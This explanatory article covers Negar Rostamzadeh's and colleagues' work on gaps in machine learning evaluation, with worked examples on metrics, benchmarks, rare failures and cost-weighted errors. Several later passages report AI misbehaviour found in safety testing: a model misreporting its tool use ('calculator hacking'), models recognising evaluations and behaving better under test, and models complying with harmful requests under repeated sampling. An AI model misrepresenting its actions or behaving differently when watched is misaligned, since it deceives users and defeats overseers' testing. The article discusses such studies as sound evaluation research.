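# Negar Rostamzadeh on Evaluation Gaps and Testing Beyond Distributions in Machine Learning

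## Judging a learning method and judging a model for use

Negar Rostamzadeh is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning models behave and how researchers should test them. According to her Google Research and Mila profiles, she is a staff research scientist on Google's Responsible AI team, an industry member of the AI research institute Mila, and an adjunct professor of computer science at McGill University. She earned her doctorate in video understanding at the University of Trento, and later moved from computer vision towards the reliability, social effects and evaluation of AI systems. She now researches data attribution, which traces how training data shapes what a model learns and does.

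Rostamzadeh makes her main arguments about testing in two co-written papers. She led *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021), written with Ben Hutchinson, Christina Greer and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Hutchinson led *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), which the same four wrote with Katherine Heller. In both, the co-authors argue that the usual tests of a model are too narrow to show whether it is fit for a particular use.

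### Training data, test data and benchmarks

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Suppose engineers at a factory want to find cracked welds in photographs. An inspector labels 1,000 photographs "cracked" or "sound". A learning algorithm, or learner, fits a model to 800 of them, the training data. The engineers hold back the other 200 as test data and compare the model's answers with the inspector's labels. If they pick the 200 at random from the 1,000, the test data are I.I.D. ("independent and identically distributed") with the training data, meaning that both come from the same distribution, or pattern of common and rare cases.

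A metric turns the comparison into a number. If 20 of the 200 test welds are cracked and the model flags 16 welds, 12 of them correctly, it has found 12 cracks, missed 8, raised 4 false alarms and correctly passed 176 sound welds. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions, here 188 out of 200, or 94%. In its entries on metrics, Google warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. A model that called every weld sound would score 90% here and find no cracks. Precision is the share of flagged welds that are cracked (12 of 16, or 75%). Recall is the share of cracked welds that the model flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 67%.

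Hutchinson and colleagues misstate two related measures in an appendix, so it is safer to take the definitions from elsewhere. The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision, according to *sklearn.metrics.fbeta_score*, a reference page for the scikit-learn programming library, but they write that it gives more weight to recall. For the weld model, F0.5 is 71%, closer to the precision of 75% than F1 is. They also give the wrong denominator for specificity, which is the share of sound welds that the model passes (176 of 180). The false positive rate equals one minus specificity, according to ML Cheatsheet, but this does not hold under the appendix's formula. Neither error affects the counts in their survey, which group metrics by family.

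Why should 200 photographs say anything about the next 10,000? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning. For a model f and n test examples, each an input x with a label y, the measured error is the average of the individual errors:

measured error = (1/n) × Σ error(f(x), y)

This average estimates the expected error, which is the average error the model would make on an unlimited supply of examples from the same distribution. The estimate is justified if the model is independent of the test data, the test examples are an I.I.D. sample, and there are enough of them. With 200 photographs, sampling error alone means the weld model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. An error bar shows this range. Researchers use a significance test to check whether the difference between two models is larger than chance would easily produce.

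A benchmark is a fixed dataset and metric on which many research groups compare their models, usually with a public leaderboard. The practice owes much to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which adopted shared tasks with hidden test data in the late 1980s to find out whether the research it funded was making progress. DARPA used the test scores to judge methods, not to certify products.

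### Two purposes of evaluation

Hutchinson and colleagues compare asking "Is this a good model?" to asking "Is this a good glass?" Neither question can be answered without knowing the use and the goal. A parent who wants to avoid broken glass is looking for something a toddler can drink from, while an employee who wants to impress the boss is looking for something to serve wine in. The same glass can suit one of them and not the other.

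They then distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A learner-centric evaluation tests a model to judge the learning method that produced it. A researcher who proposes a new algorithm trains a model with it, scores the model, and draws a conclusion about the algorithm; the model may never be used again. Evaluations that use a model to learn about its training data, or to see how well a learner performs with limited computing power, are also learner-centric. An application-centric evaluation tests a model to judge how it will work in a particular use. It considers the model together with its ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions and technical components among which the model will operate. For the factory, that includes the inspector who rechecks flagged welds, the speed of the line, and what happens to a customer when a crack is missed.

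The difference in purpose changes what evaluators need to measure. Many models output a score, such as a 0.7 chance of a crack, and an application needs a threshold above which somebody acts. A researcher comparing learning methods does not have to choose one and can look at the scores across all possible thresholds. By "robustness", people studying a learning method tend to mean that it still works when its training data change, while people deploying a model tend to mean that its output does not change much when an input changes in a harmless way.

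Hutchinson and colleagues object that people who choose models for use borrow evaluations that researchers designed for judging learning methods. They do not rank science above product testing, or product testing above science. They discuss John Hooker, who in 1995 dismissed competitive testing as development rather than research, but they disagree with him because they think engineering research has legitimate goals of its own.

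### What 200 papers reported

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 conference papers to see which kind of evaluation researchers publish. Half were on natural language processing, the field that deals with text and speech, with 20 from each annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2017 to 2021. The other half were on computer vision. Of these, 75 came from CVPR, the field's leading conference, with 25 drawn at random from each year from 2019 to 2021. The other 25 came from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a conference on medical imaging. The team divided the papers among themselves by field and recorded each paper's metrics, whether its test data came from the same distribution as its training data, and any further analysis. Five papers evaluated no model. The results for the other 195 are as follows.

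| | ACL (97 papers) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used I.I.D. test data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Used other test data | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Reported error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| Commonest family of metrics | Accuracy (47) | AUC (32) | Distance (14) | Accuracy (76) |

The first two rows overlap, since at least 33 papers used both kinds of test data. That leaves 142 papers, nearly three quarters, with no test outside the training distribution. The other 53 include some with the kind of test one would hope for, such as training a model on texts about earthquakes and testing it on texts about floods. But 53 is a generous count, because the authors' scheme also classes reference translations and hand-compiled word lists as "not I.I.D.", and a paper that scores a translation system against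 human translations has not necessarily tested it on an unfamiliar kind of text.

About a quarter of the ACL papers reported statistical significance and none of the 73 CVPR papers did, although phrases like "significantly better" were fairly common across the sample. MICCAI papers were the most likely to show error bars (10 of 25). The choice of metrics depended on each field's tasks. After accuracy, the most common metrics in ACL papers were the F-score (45 papers) and precision (43), a family that includes BLEU, which measures how many word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human one. CVPR papers relied on AUC, a family of metrics that average over all thresholds. MICCAI papers mostly measured distance, for example between a model's outline of an organ and a doctor's. Over the whole sample, the most common families were accuracy (76 papers), F-score and overlap together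 (74), precision (48) and AUC (44).

Most of these metrics don't fully distinguish between kinds of mistakes. For example, a second weld model that misses 4 cracks and raises 8 false alarms has the same 94% accuracy as the first, but it lets half as many cracked welds through.

Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in the sample, although the field was well aware of the issue when the papers were published. They rarely found error analyses, concrete examples of a model's behaviour, or results broken down by subgroup. Some test data were old, including a 2003 set of labelled news text that two papers used. Few authors discussed trade-offs between accuracy and computing resources, which engineers routinely weigh.

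They attribute this to the two fields' mostly learner-centric goals. Accuracy on I.I.D. test data is sensible to report if the aim is to learn whether a method generalises. This plausibly explains the choice of data and metrics, but it is a weaker excuse for the last rows of counts. A claim that one learner beats another depends on the difference being larger than chance would produce, and only 31 of 195 papers reported a test of that. On this point, the surveyed papers fall short even as learner-centric evaluations.

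The survey is small-scale, as its authors say. Its 25 MICCAI papers come from a single year and are too few to support much of a conclusion about medical imaging, and the years covered differ between venues. The people making the argument also coded the papers, and they don't report how often two of them agreed on the same paper. They found no fairness analyses among 195 papers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% if the papers are treated as a simple random sample. The survey also relies only on published papers, as its authors acknowledge. A company may test a model in ways that it never publishes, so the counts show what researchers report and are weak evidence of what developers do before a launch. A fair amount of miscoding would not erase the large contrasts, such as 175 papers against 53, but it might erase small differences between venues.

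In a later, larger review on a related topic, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They began with 46,114 articles from six conferences, narrowed them by keyword and then with a language model, and had 29 experts make the final selection and code the papers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

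The 16.0% is close to the 15.9% of earlier papers (31 of 195) that reported significance, but this doesn't show that nothing changed, because the two figures measure different things. Bean and colleagues counted a paper if it either estimated uncertainty or ran a test, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues counted significance and error bars separately. Between 16% and 29% of the earlier papers did at least one, depending on how far those two groups overlap. The earlier sample also contains all kinds of papers that evaluate a model, while the later one contains only papers that propose a new benchmark. The samples share only one conference, ACL, for two years. Bean and colleagues also had 46 papers coded twice, and agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Still, in 2024 as in 2017, a reader of these conferences could not assume that a paper would include an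 error bar.

### The case for benchmarks as rankings

Defenders of benchmarks can answer much of this criticism by arguing that a test score may rank learning methods correctly even if it is a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere.

The evidence comes largely from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, matching the photo-sharing site, the upload dates and the instructions to the people who checked the labels. Every model did worse on the new test set, most by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

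The drop had three possible causes. One was chance, but with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. Another was that years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores. If so, the latest models should have dropped the most, because they had been tuned the most, but they dropped the least. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite all their care.

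They had retested models already trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and trained new models on a different dataset. They made the dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as unlike it as they could manage, with unrelated categories, images crawled from the web, and labels derived from captions with no human check. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount. This result is stronger for learner-centric purposes because it shows that the merit of the methods carried over, independent of any particular trained model.

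In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute rankings to science, rather than scores. He accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that the data is biased and the workers who label it are treated poorly, but still holds that benchmarks drove real progress.

The defence has limits even when the aim is only to rank models. Salaudeen and Hardt picked designs that each marked a notable shift, and rankings hold more easily between models far apart in quality than between near-ties. In the test by Recht and colleagues, the model that had ranked first fell to third and the one that had ranked fourth rose to first, though both were 72.2% accurate. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a more extreme case from sociology, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how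 children's lives would turn out. When the organisers resampled the test data, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time, which a leaderboard without error bars would not show.

Hardt concedes a further difficulty with language models. They train on vast crawls of the web, so a weaker model may outrank a better one because it trained on more material like the test. Training every model on the same task data before the test can correct for that. No such remedy exists for benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. These benchmarks now get the most attention, but they lack the stability of the ImageNet years.

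Where rankings do hold, they support learner-centric evaluation. Salaudeen and Hardt defend benchmarks as tools for advancing science, but warn against extending the result to scores as measures of what a model can do. Someone choosing a model for use needs to know whether it is better than the alternatives and whether it is good enough. A stable ranking helps with the first question, and may let a developer try five models instead of forty, but it doesn't answer the second. The top model on the original ImageNet test got 17% of images wrong there and 28% wrong on the new images. A firm that could tolerate 20% errors would have bought the model based on its original score, then found that it made too many errors on the new images, even though the ranking had barely changed.

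Even an accurate score would not be enough to justify using the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the move from "this model performs well on the task" to "we should use it for this purpose" as a separate inference with three conditions. The rule for acting on the score has to reflect the costs and benefits of acting, be fair across the relevant groups of people, and not have bad effects on the wider system compared with other rules. To meet the first condition, the factory needs to know the costs of a missed crack and a needless repair, which the 200 photographs don't show.

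## Why accuracy on a test distribution is not enough

Developers can make a test more relevant by matching its data to the model's intended use. If the factory is about to switch to a new steel supplier, its engineers can test the model on photographs of welds in the new steel. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) that better matching does not go far enough. Their criticism concerns tests for distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Researchers who run these tests change the reference dataset but still average the errors as before. A model that is 99% accurate on well-matched data may still have a severe fault in the remaining 1%.

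Tests of language systems were once broader. In 1986 Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed testing a system on two sets of examples. A random sample would check how well it handled concepts, and a designed set, which phrased the same meaning in different ways, would check how well it handled language. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that statistical methods were so successful in the 1990s that researchers came to rely on held-out samples alone.

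### The shortcomings of common tests

The paper announces six shortcomings of common practice but has headings for only five. The sixth may be the habit of testing models in isolation from the systems they will join, which the paper mentions in passing.

Rostamzadeh and her coauthors first object that testers treat all examples as equal. Since every test example has the same weight, the score depends mostly on common cases. If people appear in only a few of the test images, mistakes on those images barely affect the score. The score also leaves out the context of a mistake. Missing a stop sign lowers a detector's score by the same amount whether the street is empty or full of cyclists.

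Testers also treat all failures as equal. Mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, though it is far more demeaning. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to saving effort, because judging errors in context takes labour. They see the same pattern in research on unfair language models, much of which concentrates on gender because datasets with gender labels are easier to assemble.

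Corner cases, which are rare or extreme inputs, go unnoticed because testers report how many examples a model failed and seldom look for a pattern among them. Some researchers do look for patterns, either through disaggregated evaluations, which report results separately for subgroups of people or kinds of input, or through robustness tests, which add typing errors to text or use natural images that are hard for models. But developers have no integrated process that includes these methods, even for critical systems. They also keep no standard record of the tests they ran and the ones the model failed. Model cards, short documents published alongside a model, could hold such a record, but most give only held-out accuracy and sometimes a breakdown by subgroup.

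The paper does not measure how common these habits are, but the same group's survey of 200 papers, published a year later, supports its complaint about missing breakdowns.

### Weighing errors by their cost

Suppose a developer tests two image models for a car on 10,000 street images, 100 of which show pedestrians. An error on a pedestrian image has a weight of 100, and any other error has a weight of 1.

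| | Ordinary errors | Pedestrian errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 99% | 5,050 |
| Model B | 110 | 5 | 98.85% | 610 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it fails on half of the pedestrian images, and its errors do eight times as much harm. Chance could easily produce the gap in accuracy in a sample of this size, but the gap on pedestrian images, 50 errors against 5, is far too large to be chance.

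The general measure here is expected loss, the average cost per input. If inputs fall into several kinds, then

expected loss = Σ (share of inputs) × (error rate) × (cost per error)

with one term for each kind. For model A, pedestrian images contribute 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 and the rest contribute 0.005, for a total of 0.505 per image. Model B's total is 0.061. If every error costs 1, the formula reduces to the plain error rate, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy has already chosen a set of costs, whether or not anybody would defend them.

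Nobody knows whether a pedestrian error is as bad as 100 ordinary ones, but often the exact figure doesn't matter. Model B comes out ahead as long as a pedestrian error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an ordinary one, and few people would put it lower than that. In closer cases, the choice of weights may decide the result. Hutchinson and colleagues name six assumptions behind common practice, one of which is that all failures are equivalent. They recommend a cost matrix, a table that gives a weight to each kind of confusion. If the harms are too different to put on one scale, they recommend reporting the errors separately.

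### Failures that the sample does not contain

Costs can only correct the weight of errors that appear in the test. Suppose model B also has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. The chance that a random test of 10,000 images contains no example of it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so the developer will miss it about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need about 300,000 images. A fleet of cars that processes a million images a day would meet it about ten times a day.

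Using expected loss does not help here. If each occurrence of the fault carries a loss of 100,000 units, the fault adds 1 unit per image to the true expected loss, about sixteen times the 0.061 that the developer measured. In nine samples out of ten, it adds nothing to the measured loss. In most of the others, it appears once and adds 10 units per image. No single test gives the correct estimate, although the average over many repetitions would.

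Rostamzadeh and colleagues do not separate the complaint about wrong weights from the complaint about missing cases, but the two need different remedies. A developer can fix wrong weights within a distribution by keeping the same 10,000 images and changing the metric. Only missing cases give a reason to go beyond distributions, as the paper's title proposes. For those, someone has to think of the fault and build a test for it, or find a way to make it appear more often.

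The possibility of attack is another reason to design tests. Rostamzadeh and her co-authors mention Meltdown, a security vulnerability in computer hardware, as an example of a rare event with unsafe results. But attackers look for such flaws on purpose. Once they know an input that makes a system fail, they can use it as often as they like, so its frequency in ordinary use is no longer a good guide to the risk.

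### What software engineers do instead

Rostamzadeh and colleagues turn to software engineering for a remedy. A programmer writing a unit test picks an input for a small piece of code and states in advance what the output should be. Tests for a function that converts dates might include 29 February and an empty field. Even if users rarely enter these, the function needs fixing if it can't handle them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues see counterparts in machine learning, such as changing one detail of a sentence that shouldn't affect a language model's output and checking that the output stays the same.

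An integration test checks whether components work together. A pedestrian detector and a car's route-planning software may each perform well alone, but the errors of one may compound those of the other. In test-driven development, programmers plan tests throughout a project and often write them before the code. Writing tests for even a moderate-sized software project takes hundreds of person-hours. Rostamzadeh and her co-authors say that machine learning developers tend to give testing a small part of the schedule and rely on a fixed snapshot of data.

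Their recommendations cover the conditions, processes and artifacts of testing. For conditions, they ask developers to design tests for the corner cases that matter to the task, and to rank failures by severity so that the worst are tested and fixed first. Misclassifying a can on the street is a corner case for a self-driving car, but a far less urgent one than misclassifying a pedestrian. They also ask developers to check whether failures affect some groups of people more than others, and to test the model together with the other components of the system.

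The advice on processes is to start planning tests when a team chooses its problem, write down desired behaviours as test cases, and involve people with different perspectives, including those the system will affect. The advice on artifacts, the documents that testing produces, is to expand model cards to include fuller test results, an account of how the team chose its test cases, and any audits.

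They offer these as considerations rather than a procedure, and they do not test them on a model. They also hope that such practices can provide "strong, reliable, and transparent guarantees", which is too much to expect. Passing a thousand designed tests shows only that a model handled those thousand cases. Whether it will handle the next one depends on how well the tests cover the possibilities, which is harder to judge for a learned model than for ordinary code.

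### Missing specifications and visible tests

A programmer can test a date converter against a specification, which states what it should do with every input. Engineers often train a model because nobody can write such a specification. People can label an image as showing a pedestrian, but they can't list the rules for deciding, so they can't derive a complete set of tests. A passed test is also weaker evidence for a learned model than for an ordinary program. If two inputs follow the same path through a program, a test of one is evidence about the other. Testers can't identify such paths in a learned model, and a model that recognises a pedestrian in fog may miss a pedestrian carrying an umbrella in fog.

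Testers can check some of a model's behaviour without a full specification. They can require that a harmless change to the input, such as a typing error, leaves the answer the same, or they can specify only what the model must never do. Developers can also write rules of conduct for chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes testing the model against principles for its behaviour with teenagers, which the company sets out in its Model Spec. Such rules still need interpretation, but testers can derive test cases from them.

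The other difficulty is that programmers can see their tests, and often write them. Machine learning developers are not supposed to look at the test data, because they might tune the model to those examples and make it worse on everything else. Hutchinson and colleagues reply in the 2022 paper that much depends on incentives. Researchers competing for a place on a leaderboard might overfit deliberately, while developers of a real application may have good reason not to, for example because they belong to the community that will live with the results. Hutchinson and colleagues add that this incentive may fail when the developers come from a different society.

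The reply addresses cheating, but a team can overfit without cheating. If a conscientious team fixes every failure in a visible test suite, its model will end up fitted to that suite, and the pass rate will no longer be a fair estimate of how the model performs on anything else. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves note elsewhere in the paper that researchers can game a metric unintentionally. Recht and colleagues found that years of competition on ImageNet had not inflated the latest scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but ImageNet's competitors were not patching individual test failures.

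A better answer is to keep two sets of tests. OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, to check that GPT-6 Astra now resisted them. There is no harm in developers seeing these regression tests. In other tests of known kinds of attack, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Success on that half is evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned something more general than the answers to known attacks.

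### OpenAI's deployment simulation

If averages over a sample are as uninformative as the 2021 paper suggests, deliberately difficult tests should predict problems better. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They studied several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

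For comparison, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which cover only disallowed content and are drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

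The lead on large changes is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the prompts gave no direction of change. Without that category, the difficult prompts are right in 7 of 10 cases and the alternative in 9. The result still counts against using difficult cases to estimate frequency, though they were never well suited to that. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns readers not to take error rates on such prompts as typical of ordinary use.

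The simulation can also reveal failures nobody thought to test for, an advantage the 2021 paper does not consider. One example is a behavior of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. A tester is unlikely to have listed it as a corner case in advance.

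Realistic conversations also don't look like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. A model that can recognise a designed test may behave better in it, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a stop-sign detector.

Across all the releases, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers. But for GPT-5.4 the team predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer estimate. A behaviour this common should appear many times in a large sample, so rarity does not explain the error.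 The team traces most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which supports the 2021 paper's advice to test a model together with the components around it.

The team had also registered its hypotheses before seeing how GPT-5.4 behaved in use. It found no support for its main hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

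The method works better when the sample closely resembles actual use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in the older conversations.

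On rare failures, the OpenAI team's position is close to that of the 2021 paper. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain. As in the pedestrian example, the simulation would miss the failure about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues still recommend stress tests for such risks.

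### Making rare failures less rare

As a compromise between random samples and designed tests, a developer can deliberately collect more examples of a rare case than a random sample would contain, then correct for this with weights. In the pedestrian example, half of the 10,000 test images could show pedestrians, instead of 1%. If each pedestrian image then gets a weight of 0.02 (1% divided by 50%) and each other image a weight of 1.98, the weighted average estimates the same expected loss as before, but uses 5,000 pedestrian images instead of 100.

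*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. To need fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

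In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search over prompts instead. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive answers. However, their starting prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

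These methods let a developer estimate how often a rare failure occurs while still working from the distribution, which weakens the case that designed tests are the only alternative to averages. But the developer has to know what to look for. Oversampling is possible for a known category such as pedestrians, but nobody could have oversampled calculator hacking before knowing that it existed. Williams and colleagues expect biased sampling to extend their method to rarer risks, but warn that it will not be enough if a new model has abilities that users of the old one had no reason to use.

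## Six assumptions that reduce fitness for use to accuracy

Even a developer who weights every error properly and finds the rare ones learns only about the model's answers. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that common evaluations leave out much more than error weights and rare errors. They set out six assumptions, each building on the last, that someone would have to make to treat a model's accuracy on a test sample as a measure of its fitness for use. Each assumption simplifies the evaluator's job but leaves out something that matters. They call these omissions evaluation gaps and identify eight.

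### The chain of approximations

The chain of assumptions starts from the goal of an application-centric evaluation, which is to understand how a model will interact with its ecosystem. In the notation below, X stands for the inputs, Ŷ for the model's answers and Y for the ground truth, meaning the labels the evaluator treats as correct. Lowercase letters stand for a single answer and its label, E for an average, P for a probability, and a prime mark (′) for the test sample.

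| Assumption | Approximation | What the evaluator ignores | Evaluation gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Everything except the effects of using the model | Provenance; social responsibilities |
| Abstractability from context | Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Everything except inputs, answers and labels | System considerations; interpretive epistemics |
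| Input myopia | Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y) | The inputs | Disaggregated analyses |
| Quantifiability | Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E{Utility(ŷ, y)} | Differences in kind between harms, and between people | Incommensurables |
| Equivalent failures | E{Utility(ŷ, y)} ≈ P(ŷ = y) | Differences in how bad mistakes are | Disparate harms and benefits |
| Test data validity | P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′) | Differences between the test and actual use | Data drifts |

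If all six approximations hold, an evaluator can learn roughly all there is to know about using the model from its accuracy on the test sample, P(ŷ′ = y′). Rostamzadeh and her coauthors compare their notation to pseudo-code, an informal sketch of a program. They define no margin of error for ≈, so the chain shows where an evaluator loses information but not how much.

### The six steps in a grocery app

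Hutchinson and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with a hypothetical app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries. Real apps now do this. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI to describe images, then tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of products.

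An evaluator who assumes consequentialism, in the paper's sense, judges the grocery app only by the effects of using it. That leaves out how the app was made: whether people consented to the use of their data, whether the workers who labelled it were paid fairly, and how much energy the training took. It also leaves out social responsibilities, such as respecting human rights and giving disabled people a say in decisions about them. The authors ask whether blind people helped design the app, and whether it will encourage riskier uses of similar models, such as identifying medicines. The second worry is realistic, since about 45% of the people in the survey said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it.

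The next assumption is that photographs and labels can stand in for the ecosystem, and the model's answers for the model. The evaluator then doesn't consider whether a person can step in when the model's confidence is low, or whether the app nudges shoppers towards products it recognises. Accuracy is also the same whether or not somebody catches the model's mistakes. In the survey, half of the respondents used remote sighted helpers at least weekly to identify products, but more than half said they rarely, if ever, checked an AI description with a sighted person.

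Reducing the ecosystem to labels also assumes that each photograph has one correct answer that the evaluator can know. Garg and colleagues found that captions by paid online workers varied in correctness and detail, so they wrote their own labels, giving the product, brand and variety, and discarded photographs they could not agree on. This made the test cleaner, but it meant that they, rather than users, decided how much detail a correct answer needs. "Beans" may be enough for one cook but useless to another, and one respondent complained of getting that answer.

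Input myopia means ignoring the photograph once the model has answered. The evaluator then can't see whether mistakes fall mostly on uncommon products, and therefore on people who cook less common cuisines or follow medical diets. Garg and colleagues kept track of the inputs. The best of their four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, identified 84% of products overall, but 98.5% in clear photographs, 74.9% in flawed ones, and 63.6% when a photograph was blurred, badly framed and rotated all at once.

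Quantifiability is the assumption that a single number can express what an answer is worth to one person, and that it makes sense to average these numbers over many people. But a mistake can waste a user's time, harm their health or expose private information, and a correct answer can let someone cook without asking for help. In the survey, 56% would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, while 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. The average also depends on what the evaluator counts. If every photograph has equal weight, a person who takes fifty a day counts fifty times as much as a person who takes one.

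If all failures are equivalent, every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0. The average value is then 1 × P(right) + 0 × P(wrong), which is the probability of a right answer. One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where the husband was very allergic to peaches. That mistake would only keep him from eating pears, but the reverse mistake could put him in hospital. Either mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount as confusing two shapes of pasta. Metrics for numerical predictions have a similar flaw. Mean absolute error, the average size of the mistakes, is the same whether an app reads a use-by date three days too early or three days too late.

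Finally, the evaluator assumes that accuracy on the test sample matches accuracy in people's pantries. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only on clear photographs would expect errors on 1.5% of products, but users with flawed photographs would get errors on 25%. The evaluator can't use the 84% to predict accuracy in a real pantry either, because Garg and colleagues left out photographs that were neither clearly good nor clearly flawed. Data can also drift after the test as manufacturers redesign packages or the app changes what its users buy. Some current models can tell tests from real use and behave differently, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, although *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites studies that found little effect in most models.

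### Whether the first assumption is consequentialism

Hutchinson and colleagues define consequentialism as the view that only consequences make actions good or bad. By that definition, a consequentialist can object to much of what they list under provenance. Emissions from training a model are a consequence of the decision to train it, and the harm to badly paid labellers is a consequence of how a company hired them. Anyone deciding whether to build the grocery app should count both. These harms are irrelevant only when deciding whether to release a model that already exists, because withholding it would not undo them.

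The way the paper sorts the gaps shows the problem. It lists the energy used to train a model under consequentialism but the energy used to run it under abstractability from context, though both are consequences. We don't need a moral theory to explain why an evaluator who considers only what happens after release misses the training energy, since training happens before release.

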